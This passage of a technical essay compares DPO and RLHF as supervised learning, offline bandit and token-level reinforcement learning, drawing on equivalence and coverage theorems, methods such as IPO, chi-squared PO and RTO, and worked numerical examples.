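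Even with a fixed reward, a learner can gain more than information from practice. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a Sudoku puzzle, where filling in extra squares makes the rest easier even though the original clues already determine the answer. Similarly, the rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so a program that learns by playing against itself gets no outside information, but researchers still call this reinforcement learning. The data-processing inequality shows that sampling is unnecessary for a learner with unlimited computing power, but that is no reason to stop calling PPO reinforcement learning.

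### When RLHF and DPO return the same policy

Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF produces the same policy that a supervised method would find directly. They distinguish global reward models, which take the whole response as input and output a number, from local ones, which use the log-probability that some policy gives to the response. Every policy therefore defines one local reward.

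Their Theorem 2.2 leaves out the reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, or randomness, with a weight of one. Its main assumption is that the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the local reward models. The proof has two steps.

1. The supervised method looks for the local reward that best fits the labelled pairs, and RLHF looks for the best-fitting reward model. Both use the Bradley–Terry likelihood and the same data, and by assumption they choose from the same set of functions. So they find the same reward, log π̂(y|x), where π̂ is the policy that the supervised method returns.

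2. RLHF then maximises expected reward plus entropy. By the algebra of lines 1 to 4, this means finding the policy closest in KL divergence to a distribution proportional to exp(reward). Here exp(log π̂) is just π̂, which is already a probability distribution and which the network can represent. The closest policy to π̂ is π̂ itself.

Theorem 2.3 restores the reference policy and so covers DPO itself. DPO's implicit reward is log(π/π_ref), but the reward model's candidates still have the form log π, so the two sets need not match. Swamy and colleagues therefore add a realisability assumption, that the network can represent the policies that would be best under the DPO loss, with and without π_ref, if any distribution were allowed. The DPO optimum is then the reference-free optimum multiplied by π_ref and rescaled to sum to one. (The printed proof omits the rescaling constant at one step,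 but the constant depends only on the prompt, so the conclusion stands.) RLHF with a KL penalty also multiplies π_ref by exp(reward), and it gives the same policy. In the three-response example, reinforcement learning on DPO's implicit rewards would lead back to the policy that DPO had already found.

Shi and colleagues obtain a similar result without assuming realisability, by including π_ref in their definition of matching classes. If the reward model can express exactly the rewards β log(π/π_ref) that the policy can, RLHF and DPO score equally well on line 1, even if neither can represent the true reward. This is compatible with Gopalan and colleagues' example, in which DPO training made a one-parameter policy less likely to produce the best response, because that example compares DPO with a learner that knew the true reward. A reward model with the same single parameter would have had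 the same error as DPO, and reinforcement learning would have carried that error into the policy.

In practice, reward models and policies often differ in size. Shi and colleagues note that InstructGPT had a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion. They prove that RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can express the true reward but the policy class lacks the optimal policy. DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the policy class contains the optimal policy but the reward model can't express the true reward.

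Both of Swamy and colleagues' theorems also make the strong assumption that training finds the exact optimum at every stage. In Anthropic's dialogue dataset, for instance, each pair has a single label, so a flexible enough policy can keep reducing the loss without ever reaching a minimum.

The first version of the proofs also assumed a single optimum. A revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to ICLR 2026, removes this assumption and shows that the two methods have the same set of optima. This holds for any dataset, however small or narrow. But a narrow dataset leaves many policies tied for best, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that two training runs will reach the same one.

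The 2025 version contains one more equivalence, Theorem 2.4, about a method that does sample from the policy. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) takes human-written answers as the preferred responses and the model's own samples as the rejected ones, and applies a loss like DPO's. Swamy and colleagues replace the logistic function in that loss with a linear one. The expected gradient then has two parts. One is the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the human answers. The other comes from the model's own samples, and it averages to zero because

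Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0.

Lowering the probability of every sample in proportion to how often it occurs changes nothing on average, because probabilities must sum to one. This is true whatever policies or rewards the network can represent, but it requires samples from the current policy and holds only in expectation, so any actual batch adds noise. It also depends on the linear loss. The usual logistic loss gives each pair its own weight, as line 8 does, so the terms generally don't cancel. Sampling from the policy therefore doesn't by itself make a method differ from supervised learning, although it can when the weights depend on the samples.

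### What a limited number of labels changes

Two methods with the same optimum can get different results from the same limited data. Swamy and colleagues accept this because, in their experiments, training on fresh samples beat DPO on fixed pairs even when the reward model and policy had nearly the same architecture. Shi and colleagues prove that the number of labels alone can cause such a gap.

In their example, the policy writes two tokens. Each token has d numerical features, and the reward for the first token depends on only k of them. A reward model has to find only those k features, but a DPO policy chooses the first token before the second, so it also has to account for how good the likely continuations are, which can involve all d features. With n labelled pairs, the reward model's squared error can shrink to the order of k log d / n, while DPO's is at least of the order of d/n. If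 d is 1,000 and k is 10, DPO needs roughly 14 times as many labels for the same error, ignoring constants.

The faster rate, however, requires a method that searches for the best k features, which generally takes a lot of computation. For a method that needs less, Shi and colleagues guarantee only √(k log d / n). Their lower limit for DPO applies when n is at least on the order of d², and with that many labels this guarantee is weaker than the one they prove for DPO. They also tested the idea on GPT-2-large, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of answers for safety or quality. As the number of comparisons fell, ordinary reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards.

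This result does little to weaken the supervised view, because both learners in the comparison are supervised. They fit the same labels by maximum likelihood, but the function DPO fits is more complicated because the policy writes one token at a time. Shi and colleagues find no difference in the number of labels needed when the policy and the reward model both score whole responses with the same linear features.

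### Classifying pairs and writing responses

A more serious difficulty is that users judge a DPO-trained model by the responses it writes, which may look nothing like those in the dataset. A classifier only has to correctly label new pairs that resemble the ones it trained on.

The three earlier earthquake summaries have rewards of 8.0 for A, 1.2 for B and 4.1 for C. If the dataset compares only A with C, and raters prefer A, DPO might produce either of the two policies in the table.

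| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| First trained policy | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 5.5 |
| Second trained policy | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 1.9 |

Both trained policies make A five times as probable as C, so they have the same DPO loss. With β = 1, each predicts that raters will prefer A to C 93 per cent of the time. They are equally good as classifiers, but the second policy mostly writes the worst summary, and it makes A less probable than it was before training.

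*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) tested trained policies as classifiers of preference pairs. Policies trained on fixed data classified 60 to 70 per cent of pairs correctly, significantly more than policies trained on their own samples. Yet across all the algorithms, better classifiers tended to write worse responses. Training on fixed data also did not make the winning responses more probable. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a model will write, although a correlation across different algorithms doesn't prove that accuracy itself does harm.

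Defenders of the supervised view can reply that the loss is still ordinary maximum likelihood. Many supervised learners encounter inputs unlike their training data, and failing on those inputs doesn't make their training reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning has the same mismatch, since the model trains on human answers but users judge the answers it generates.

This reply is right about how DPO fits its labels, but the comparison with supervised fine-tuning is imperfect. A model that closely matches the distribution of human answers can't put most of its probability on something else, because its probabilities must sum to one. Its likelihood on human answers is therefore a good indication of what it will write. DPO's likelihood depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the policy gives to the two responses in each pair, so it can't distinguish a policy that earns a reward of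 5.5 from one that earns 1.9.

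## The case that DPO is an offline bandit problem

A contextual bandit problem is offline when the learner has only logs of earlier choices. In online advertising, the logs record each page, the advert that an old rule chose for it and whether the reader clicked, but not what the reader would have done with a different advert. The learner must use feedback on these few logged actions to choose a probability distribution over every available action.

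DPO fits this description if prompts are the contexts and whole responses are the actions. A typical dataset records raters' judgments of two responses to each prompt, while the trained policy assigns a probability to every response it could write. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) frames preference learning this way, as do several later theoretical papers on DPO. On this view, a policy is good if it scores well on line 1, and predicting the raters' choices is only a means to that end.

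### An objective built from preferences

Azar and colleagues start from the probability that raters prefer one response to another, without assuming that responses have rewards. Their general objective, ΨPO, is

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy and y′ from whatever source supplied the dataset's responses. Ψ can be any function that never decreases. The policy therefore earns more for responses that are more likely to beat a logged one, and it pays the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy.

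DPO corresponds to choosing the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that raters prefer y to y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the objective has the same optimum as line 1.

However, log-odds are an unusual measure of success. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent adds 1.10 to its log-odds, and raising it from 97 to 99 per cent adds 1.12, so an objective built on log-odds gives slightly more weight to the second improvement. Log-odds also have no upper limit, which causes problems when raters are unanimous.

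### When every label agrees

If every rater prefers y to y′, the Bradley–Terry model can match the labels only with an infinite difference in reward. Line 3 then gives y′ a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The DPO loss likewise keeps falling as the ratio of y's probability to that of y′ grows, and a larger β only slows this growth. Starting from equal probabilities, the loss on the pair falls to 0.007 when y is 148 times as probable as y′ with β = 1, or 1.65 times as probable with β = 10. In both cases further training would push the ratio higher, so the developer has to stop it early.

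Unanimous labels are common in small samples even when people disagree. If 80 per cent of people prefer y, three raters will all choose it 51 per cent of the time, and with only one rater the label is always unanimous. In RLHF the reward model is trained on the same labels, but developers usually regularise it, so the learned difference in reward is finite and the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference policy. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by leaving out the reward model.

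Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(q) = q. The policy then maximises its chance of beating a logged response, which can't exceed one, so no preference can overwhelm the penalty. In practice IPO minimises a squared error on each pair,

(log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β))².

Multiplying the quantity in brackets by β shows that IPO's loss is smallest when the implicit reward difference on each pair is exactly one half, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference grows. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and unanimous labels, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 51 per cent at β = 10, 62 per cent at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 0.1. DPO pushes that probability towards 100 per cent at all three values of β.

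Azar and colleagues also trained small policies over three responses, using one label for each pair, with labels that gave a consistent ranking. The DPO policy ended with all its probability on the top response at every β they tried, while the IPO policy stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. They left tests on language models to later work.

### A response that nobody compared

IPO doesn't help when a response is missing from the dataset. Azar and colleagues prove that its loss has a single minimum if the dataset's source and the reference policy can produce the same responses. Their appendix gives an example where this condition fails. The reference policy gives three responses equal probability, but the dataset compares only two of them, so the loss has infinitely many minima.

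The same is true of DPO, as the earthquake summaries showed. To see how such policies score on line 1, call the responses a, b and c, set β = 1, and suppose that raters compare only a with b and prefer a 75 per cent of the time. The DPO loss reaches its minimum of 0.56 whenever a is three times as probable as b, however probable c is. The table gives two such policies. The true rewards are ln 3 (about 1.10) for a and zero for b and c, which is consistent with the raters' choices.

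| | a | b | c | Expected reward | KL divergence | Score on line 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| First trained policy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Second trained policy | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.91 | −0.88 |

The first trained policy is the best possible one, by line 3. The second is much worse than no training at all, and more comparisons of a with b would not rule it out. But if c's true reward were ln 96, or 4.56, the second policy would be the best possible one, scoring 3.51 against 1.42 for the first. Raters comparing a with b would behave identically in both cases, so no algorithm can tell from their labels alone which policy is better.

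The loss permits the second policy, but training may not reach it. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for each response, as in a lookup table, gradient descent from the reference policy would raise a's score, lower b's by the same amount and leave c's unchanged. It would end at about (0.52, 0.17, 0.30), which scores 0.48. In a language model, all responses share the same parameters, so an update that favours a over b can also raise or lower c's score substantially.

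### How much coverage each method needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO needs global coverage, while RLHF needs only the weaker condition of local coverage. They assume the dataset's responses come from the reference policy and measure coverage by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Global coverage means this ratio stays below some constant C for every response and every policy the learner considers. If the learner considers every possible policy, C must be at least the number of possible responses. Local coverage limits the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

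Suppose DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε over the reference policy's responses. Under global coverage, the trained policy's score on line 1 is then within O(C√ε) of the optimum. Without global coverage, a small error on those responses doesn't guarantee that the trained policy is close to the optimum.

The proof uses three responses, of which the reference policy produces only the first two. Suppose the implicit reward is too low by 0.1 on both of these. The errors are equal, so the policy still predicts every preference perfectly. But by line 3, each of the two is e^(−0.1/β) times as probable as it should be. With β = 0.1, their combined probability is 37 per cent, and the other 63 per cent goes to the third response. The reference policy never produces that response, so the KL divergence is infinite and the score on line 1 is minus infinity.

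RLHF needs only local coverage, provided the reward model's outputs stay between −R and R. The policy that maximises learned reward minus the KL penalty must score at least as well on that objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. Their expected learned rewards can differ by at most 2R, so β times the KL divergence is at most 2R. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence is at most 20. The reward model may be badly wrong about unfamiliar responses, but this bound limits how far the policy can move towards them. The argument does not carry over to DPO, because its implicit reward is not bounded in this way.

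RLHF and DPO differ in how they handle the KL term. RLHF measures it throughout training on new responses sampled from the policy, which need no new human labels, whereas DPO's loss uses only the responses in the dataset.

These results are consistent with the theorems that RLHF and DPO return the same policy when their models can express the same rewards, because here RLHF's reward model is bounded and DPO's implicit reward is not. Missing data can also hurt RLHF. In the example with a, b and c, a reward model bounded between −ln 3 and ln 3 could still give c the highest reward and b the lowest. The resulting policy, (0.23, 0.08, 0.69), scores −0.05, which is worse than the reference policy but far better than the −0.88 that the DPO loss permits.

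The infinite penalty in the proof also depends on the reference probability being exactly zero. If the third response had a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰ instead, it would contribute about 43 to the KL divergence, a penalty of 4.3 units of reward at β = 0.1. That is still large, since a response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred in 73 per cent of comparisons.

Song and colleagues tested their explanation with a method called HyPO, which adds an explicit KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it from the policy's own unlabelled responses. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, judged by GPT-4, from 44 to 50 per cent. A model half that size also improved on both measures. HyPO's win rates were still below those published for PPO, so unlabelled samples may not close the whole gap between DPO and PPO.

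### When the models are too simple

The coverage theorems assume that the fitted reward is accurate on the dataset, which may be impossible for a network with too few parameters. Gopalan and colleagues use their one-parameter example to argue that even global coverage isn't enough. The reference policy gives each of the three responses probability one third, so C is only 3, yet DPO can make the policy worse. This doesn't refute Song and colleagues' theorem, since the one-parameter policy can't make ε small and the dataset is heavily weighted towards one pair, but it does mean that good coverage isn't enough without realisability.

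In such cases, the result depends on which pairs the raters compare. The table shows this for the one-parameter example with β = 1. The three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and raising the parameter θ makes the first more probable and the second less probable.

| Pairs compared | θ | Probabilities | Expected reward | Score on line 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
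| First and third only | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| First and second only | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Line 1 maximised with known rewards | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

If the network could represent the optimum, and the data connected all three responses, the frequencies wouldn't matter.

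Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO to remove this dependence. It adds a free variable δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, so that the model can fit labels that the policy alone can't. A penalty restricts these variables to reward changes that would leave RLHF's best policy unchanged, at least to a first approximation when β is large. In the one-parameter example, this means adding the same amount to the rewards of the first and second responses. Setting δ to 1.5 for both and zero for the third, with βθ = −0.5, reproduces the true reward differences exactly. The policy then moves towards the second response no matter how often raters compare each pair, as long as some comparisons link all three responses.

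They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in many subjects. The original model answered 25 per cent correctly, the DPO version 27 per cent and the AuxDPO version 39 per cent. It is hard to tell how much of AuxDPO's gain comes from correcting the problem in the example, since the extra variables may also fit noise in the labels.

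Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare RLHF and DPO when rewards and log-probabilities are simple functions of numerical features. They measure how far each policy's expected reward falls short of the highest possible, without deducting a KL penalty. Let d_R be the number of features in the reward model, d_P the number in the policy and n the number of labelled pairs. When both models can represent the truth, RLHF's shortfall has a term of order √(d_R/n) and DPO's has one of order d_P/(βn). Both shortfalls also have a term proportional to β, because the penalty keeps the policies near the reference policy.

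If DPO's β is of the order of √(d_P/n), DPO's shortfall is too, and the method with fewer features to learn has the advantage. With a million pairs, 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, the estimated shortfalls are 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constants. A reward may well be simpler than the policy that maximises it, just as the rules for scoring a game can be simpler than a strategy for winning.

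The comparison changes if the reward model can't represent the true reward. Nika and colleagues find that RLHF then has an extra error that neither more data nor a different β removes. DPO's extra error is proportional to β, so a developer can shrink it by lowering β as the dataset grows. Shi and colleagues prove more general theorems that agree with this: a faulty reward model favours DPO, and a limited policy class favours RLHF. They also prove that when both models are limited and can't express the same rewards, either method can perform better, even if one model is strictly more flexible than the other.

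Shi and colleagues reproduced the pattern with GPT-2-large, using a separate model as the source of true rewards. RLHF outperformed DPO when they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, but DPO did better when they instead weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. They used online DPO in these tests, so the results support the argument about model capacity but don't measure the effect of a fixed dataset.

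### Over-optimisation and a stronger penalty

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising a policy's estimated reward while the true quality of its responses falls. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL penalties are too weak to prevent it when coverage is poor. For example, raising a response's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 0.1 adds only about 6.7 to the KL divergence, a penalty of 0.67 units of reward with β = 0.1. Yet the reference policy would almost never have produced that response for raters to judge, so the response's estimated reward is a guess.

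They measure coverage by C(π), the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It equals 1 for the reference policy and at least 10²⁸ for the policy that raised the rare response's probability. C(π) determines how much errors in the estimated reward can grow when the policy changes. Averaging an error over π's responses is the same as averaging it over π_ref's responses with weights π/π_ref, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under π is at most √C(π) times the root-mean-square error under π_ref. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is (C(π) − 1)/2, so a penalty on it directly limits how much the errors can grow.

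Huang and colleagues propose χPO, which changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log z, with z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), χPO uses z + log z. It also clips the difference between the two responses so that a single pair can't have an extreme value. The new expression corresponds to penalising the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, so the reward can still be recovered from the policy as in line 5. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty alone can make a response up to about 22,000 times as probable as it is under π_ref. With the combined penalty, the limit is about 11 times.

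Their example has four responses, a₀ to a₃, and ten preference pairs. The learner knows that a₀ has a reward of 0.5 and a₃ has zero. It also knows that one of a₁ and a₂ has a reward of 1 and the other has zero, but not which. In fact, a₁ has the reward of 1. About one time in eight, the ten pairs include neither a₁ nor a₂, and the learner may guess wrong. The table shows the results of a wrong guess, with β = 0.1 for both methods.

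| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

Both methods start from the same wrong estimate, but χPO still improves on the reference policy because it mostly chooses the response that the data cover well. Raising β to 0.5 would help DPO here, bringing its expected reward up to 0.33. But Huang and colleagues prove that in problems of this kind, no choice of β lets DPO improve as fast as χPO as the dataset grows.

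DPO also lowers the probability of both a₀ and a₃ in this example, although they are the only responses in the dataset. Researchers have often seen DPO lower the probability of preferred and rejected responses together. Song and colleagues point out that this can be beneficial if the dataset contains only mediocre responses and the network generalises well, because the lost probability may go to a better response that nobody labelled.

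The guarantee for χPO compares the trained policy with any other policy π′. With n pairs and a suitable β, the trained policy's expected reward is below that of π′ by at most order √(C(π′)/n), multiplied by factors that depend on the range of rewards and the number of policies considered. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, including the reference policy. DPO's guarantees instead depend on the largest C(π) among the policies considered, even if the best policy is well covered.

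The guarantee holds only if the policy class contains the optimum under the combined penalty and the dataset's responses come from the reference policy. The bound includes a factor of e raised to twice the largest possible reward, which is about 22,000 when that reward is 5. The best β depends on C(π′), which nobody knows in advance, and choosing β without it replaces √C(π′) with C(π′) in the bound.

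That last condition often fails, because many developers train on preference datasets collected from other models. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, construct problems with three responses. More than half of the data concern the best response, but a poor one appears only once and wins by chance. With rewards between 0 and 1, the trained policy falls short of the best available policy by more than 0.15 at least 10 per cent of the time. This holds for DPO and IPO at any β, and for χPO when β is at most one third. In a second set of problems, the starting policy is already the best available, but its good response appears rarely in the data and loses by chance, so training makes the policy worse.

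Rashidinejad and Tian consider these failures more realistic than the earlier ones. They object that Azar and colleagues' argument needs unlimited rewards, that Huang and colleagues' example changes parameters for which there are no data, and that Song and colleagues' proof relies on events whose probability approaches zero. Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER-DL, has a guarantee that doesn't require the data to come from the starting model. It scored up to 13 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges the responses.

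χPO applies an established principle of offline reinforcement learning, pessimism, which means acting as though uncertain actions are worse than they look. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, use a different form of pessimism. They look for a reward that explains the labels but gives the best policy little advantage over a baseline, which amounts to adding a term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of the baseline's responses. In the example with a, b and c, such a term would settle the probability of c. It would stay at one third if the baseline were the reference policy, and fall to zero if the baseline were the dataset's own responses. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with a term of this kind can still over-optimise if mixing two policies in the class can produce one outside it, as is the case for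 language models.

### Classification with missing labels

A sceptic might accept these results and still think the word "bandit" is unnecessary, since DPO could be described as a classifier with an incomplete training set.

But a classifier's mistakes normally don't affect which inputs it has to classify, whereas a bandit learner chooses its own actions and tends to choose those it overrates. Suppose that 100 unlabelled responses are equally good, and that the errors in their estimated rewards are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The response with the highest estimate will be overrated by about 2.5 on average, and a learner that acts on its estimates will favour that response.

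DPO has this problem too, even though it never searches for the response with the highest estimated reward, because the trained policy is always the best policy for its own implicit reward, by line 3. Overrating a response therefore means giving it too much probability. With β = 0.1, overrating one response by 1 relative to another makes the ratio of their probabilities 22,000 times too large. Huang and colleagues distinguish over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting because over-optimisation concerns cause and effect, specifically what would have happened if the model had written something that the dataset doesn't contain.

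The distinction also affects how developers should train. Deliberately underrating unfamiliar responses would usually make preference predictions worse, so a developer who only wants to predict preferences has no reason to do it. It may be necessary when the goal is to produce good responses, and χPO's guarantee depends on this kind of caution.

The sceptic is right when coverage is complete and the policy class contains the optimal policy. Song and colleagues' theorem then implies that an accurate enough classifier is also a good policy, so the bandit description adds nothing. Language models are usually far from meeting these conditions, because a dataset typically has only two labelled responses per prompt out of the vast number the model could write.

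## The case that DPO is multi-step reinforcement learning over tokens

The bandit view treats a response as one action, but a language model writes it one token at a time, and PPO also trains the model token by token. To remove this mismatch, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) rederived the DPO loss from the token-level MDP in *From r to Q⋆*. They concluded that a DPO-trained model is a Q-function, which predicts the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at the same derivation in *DPO Meets PPO*.

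### The same loss from token rewards

The state sₜ is the prompt plus the first t tokens of the response, so s₀ is the prompt alone, and the action aₜ is the next token. Each token earns a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), and raters choose between two responses with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model applied to the responses' total rewards. Scoring only the finished response is the special case in which every reward except the last is zero.

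The policy pays the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy, now token by token. The soft value V(s) is the highest expected total of future rewards, minus future penalties, that any policy can achieve from state s. It is zero once the response has ended. The soft Q-function gives the corresponding value of a particular next token:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + β log π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁).  (9)

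This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action through the value of the state it leads to. Choosing the best probabilities for the next token is the same kind of problem as line 1, and it has the same kind of solution:

π⋆(aₜ|sₜ) = exp((Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ))/β), where V(sₜ) = β log Σ exp(Q(sₜ, a)/β)  (10)

and the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. Line 10 implies that Q(sₜ, aₜ) = β log π⋆(aₜ|sₜ) + V(sₜ). Put this into line 9 and solve for the reward:

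r(sₜ, aₜ) = β log(π⋆(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)) + V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁).  (11)

Now add up line 11 over all the tokens in a response. The value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the value at the end is zero, so only the value of the prompt is left:

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) = Σ β log(π⋆(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)) + V(s₀).  (12)

A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the sum on the right is the implicit reward of the whole response. Line 12 is therefore line 5 again, with V(s₀) in place of β log Z(x). The two are equal, since each is the best achievable score for the prompt. V(s₀) cancels between two responses to the same prompt, just as the partition function did, and what remains is the DPO loss in line 7. (If a token could lead to more than one next state, the values would not cancel so neatly.)

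### What a token's log-ratio means

The second derivation gives a meaning to the probability of each token, though it changes neither the loss nor the trained model. By line 11, β log(π⋆(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)) equals the token's own reward plus the change in value it causes. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage of an action.

Suppose the model fills in two words of an earthquake summary, first "minor" or "massive" for the damage and then "no" or "many" for the injuries. The reference policy gives each option a probability of one half, and β = 1. Raters score only the finished summary.

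| Words chosen | True reward | Log-ratio of first word | Log-ratio of second word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minor, no | 2 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| minor, many | 1 | 0.51 | −0.62 | −0.11 |
| massive, no | 0 | −1.11 | 0 | −1.11 |
| massive, many | 0 | −1.11 | 0 | −1.11 |

Every total is below the true reward by 1.11, the value of the prompt. Although the reward arrives only at the end, the optimal policy's log-ratio assigns the whole loss of reward to the word "massive", because nothing the model writes afterwards can make up for it. The log-ratio therefore performs credit assignment, at least for a policy that has reached the optimum.

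Logits are the raw scores that a network computes for each token before it turns them into probabilities. Line 10 also implies that the logits, multiplied by β, equal the Q-function up to a constant shared by all tokens at that point in the text. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions and optimal Q-functions in the token-level MDP correspond one to one. The proof works backwards from the ends of responses and requires that the model never return to an earlier state, which holds because each new token makes the text longer.

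Any language model is therefore the optimal Q-function for some reward, even if it was never trained on preference labels. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the reward may be erratic and unrelated to what people want. Ordinary Q-learning approaches a solution to the Bellman equation by repeatedly moving its estimate for one state towards the reward plus its estimate for the next. DPO has no such step, because every policy satisfies line 11 for the reward that it defines. Training only selects a policy whose reward fits the labels.

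For this reason Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as inverse Q-learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from people's behaviour, instead of starting with a reward and looking for good behaviour. They concede that DPO "does not train a policy to maximize reward". It adjusts the reward, and doing so also produces the optimal policy for that reward.

Their Theorem 1 shows that DPO can represent any dense reward, meaning one that assigns rewards to individual tokens, up to equivalence. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ by Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ), where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the end of a response. Over a whole response these differences add up to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for both responses in a pair, so equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that changes of this form also leave the optimal policy unchanged.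 DPO can represent any dense reward up to equivalence because every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

In the earthquake example, raters might object to the word "massive" as soon as they read it, or only to finished summaries that contain it. If the token rewards add up to the same total for every response in both cases, the labels, the optimal policy and the log-ratios are also the same. More generally, any two token-level reward functions with the same total for every response are equivalent, because each state contains all the text so far. The token-level theorem therefore covers the same preferences and policies as the response-level one.

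### Does a trained model assign credit?

According to line 8, each DPO update multiplies the gradient for every token of the preferred response by the same weight, and the gradient for every token of the rejected response by minus that weight. If both responses begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel. After the first difference, a single pair doesn't show which word mattered. A model can learn this only by combining evidence from many pairs, and whether it does is an empirical question.

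Rafailov and colleagues examined a few examples with Pythia 2.8B trained on the Reddit summarisation data. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The trained model's log-ratios singled out both errors and hardly changed for the other words. In two more posts, the log-ratios picked out the mistakes "busted knee" and "iPhone". The researchers rightly called for a larger study, since a few examples can't establish an error rate or show how this method compares with other ways of finding mistakes.

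Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, which tested token rewards on maths problems. One reward measured how much each segment of a solution changed the chance of a correct answer, estimated by sampling continuations at several points. They compared the update from each reward with an independent estimate of the direction that would most improve accuracy, counting only the part that treats tokens of the same response differently. The average cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.84 for the sampled reward and −0.01 for a reward of the form log π − log π_ref, the same as for randomly shuffled rewards. The experiment did not use preference pairs, so it doesn't contradict the Reddit examples, but it shows that a log-ratio can have the right form and still carry no useful information about individual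 tokens.

Zhong and colleagues use DPO's log-ratios as token-level rewards in a method called reinforced token optimisation (RTO). They first train a DPO model, then train a second policy with PPO, rewarding each token by β₁ log(π_DPO/π_ref). RTO keeps the KL penalty and adds a small reward model's score for the whole response. The table compares versions of Llama 3 8B on two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers, with corrections for length or style.

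| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |

RTO also matched PPO with an eighth of the data. To explain why token rewards might help, Zhong and colleagues consider a learner searching for the best response of H tokens, using a vocabulary of A tokens. If the learner is given only a total score for each response, it may have to try all A^H responses. With a score for each token, it can rule out every response that shares a bad beginning. In their example, which has a two-token vocabulary and three-token responses, this cuts the number of tries from eight to four.

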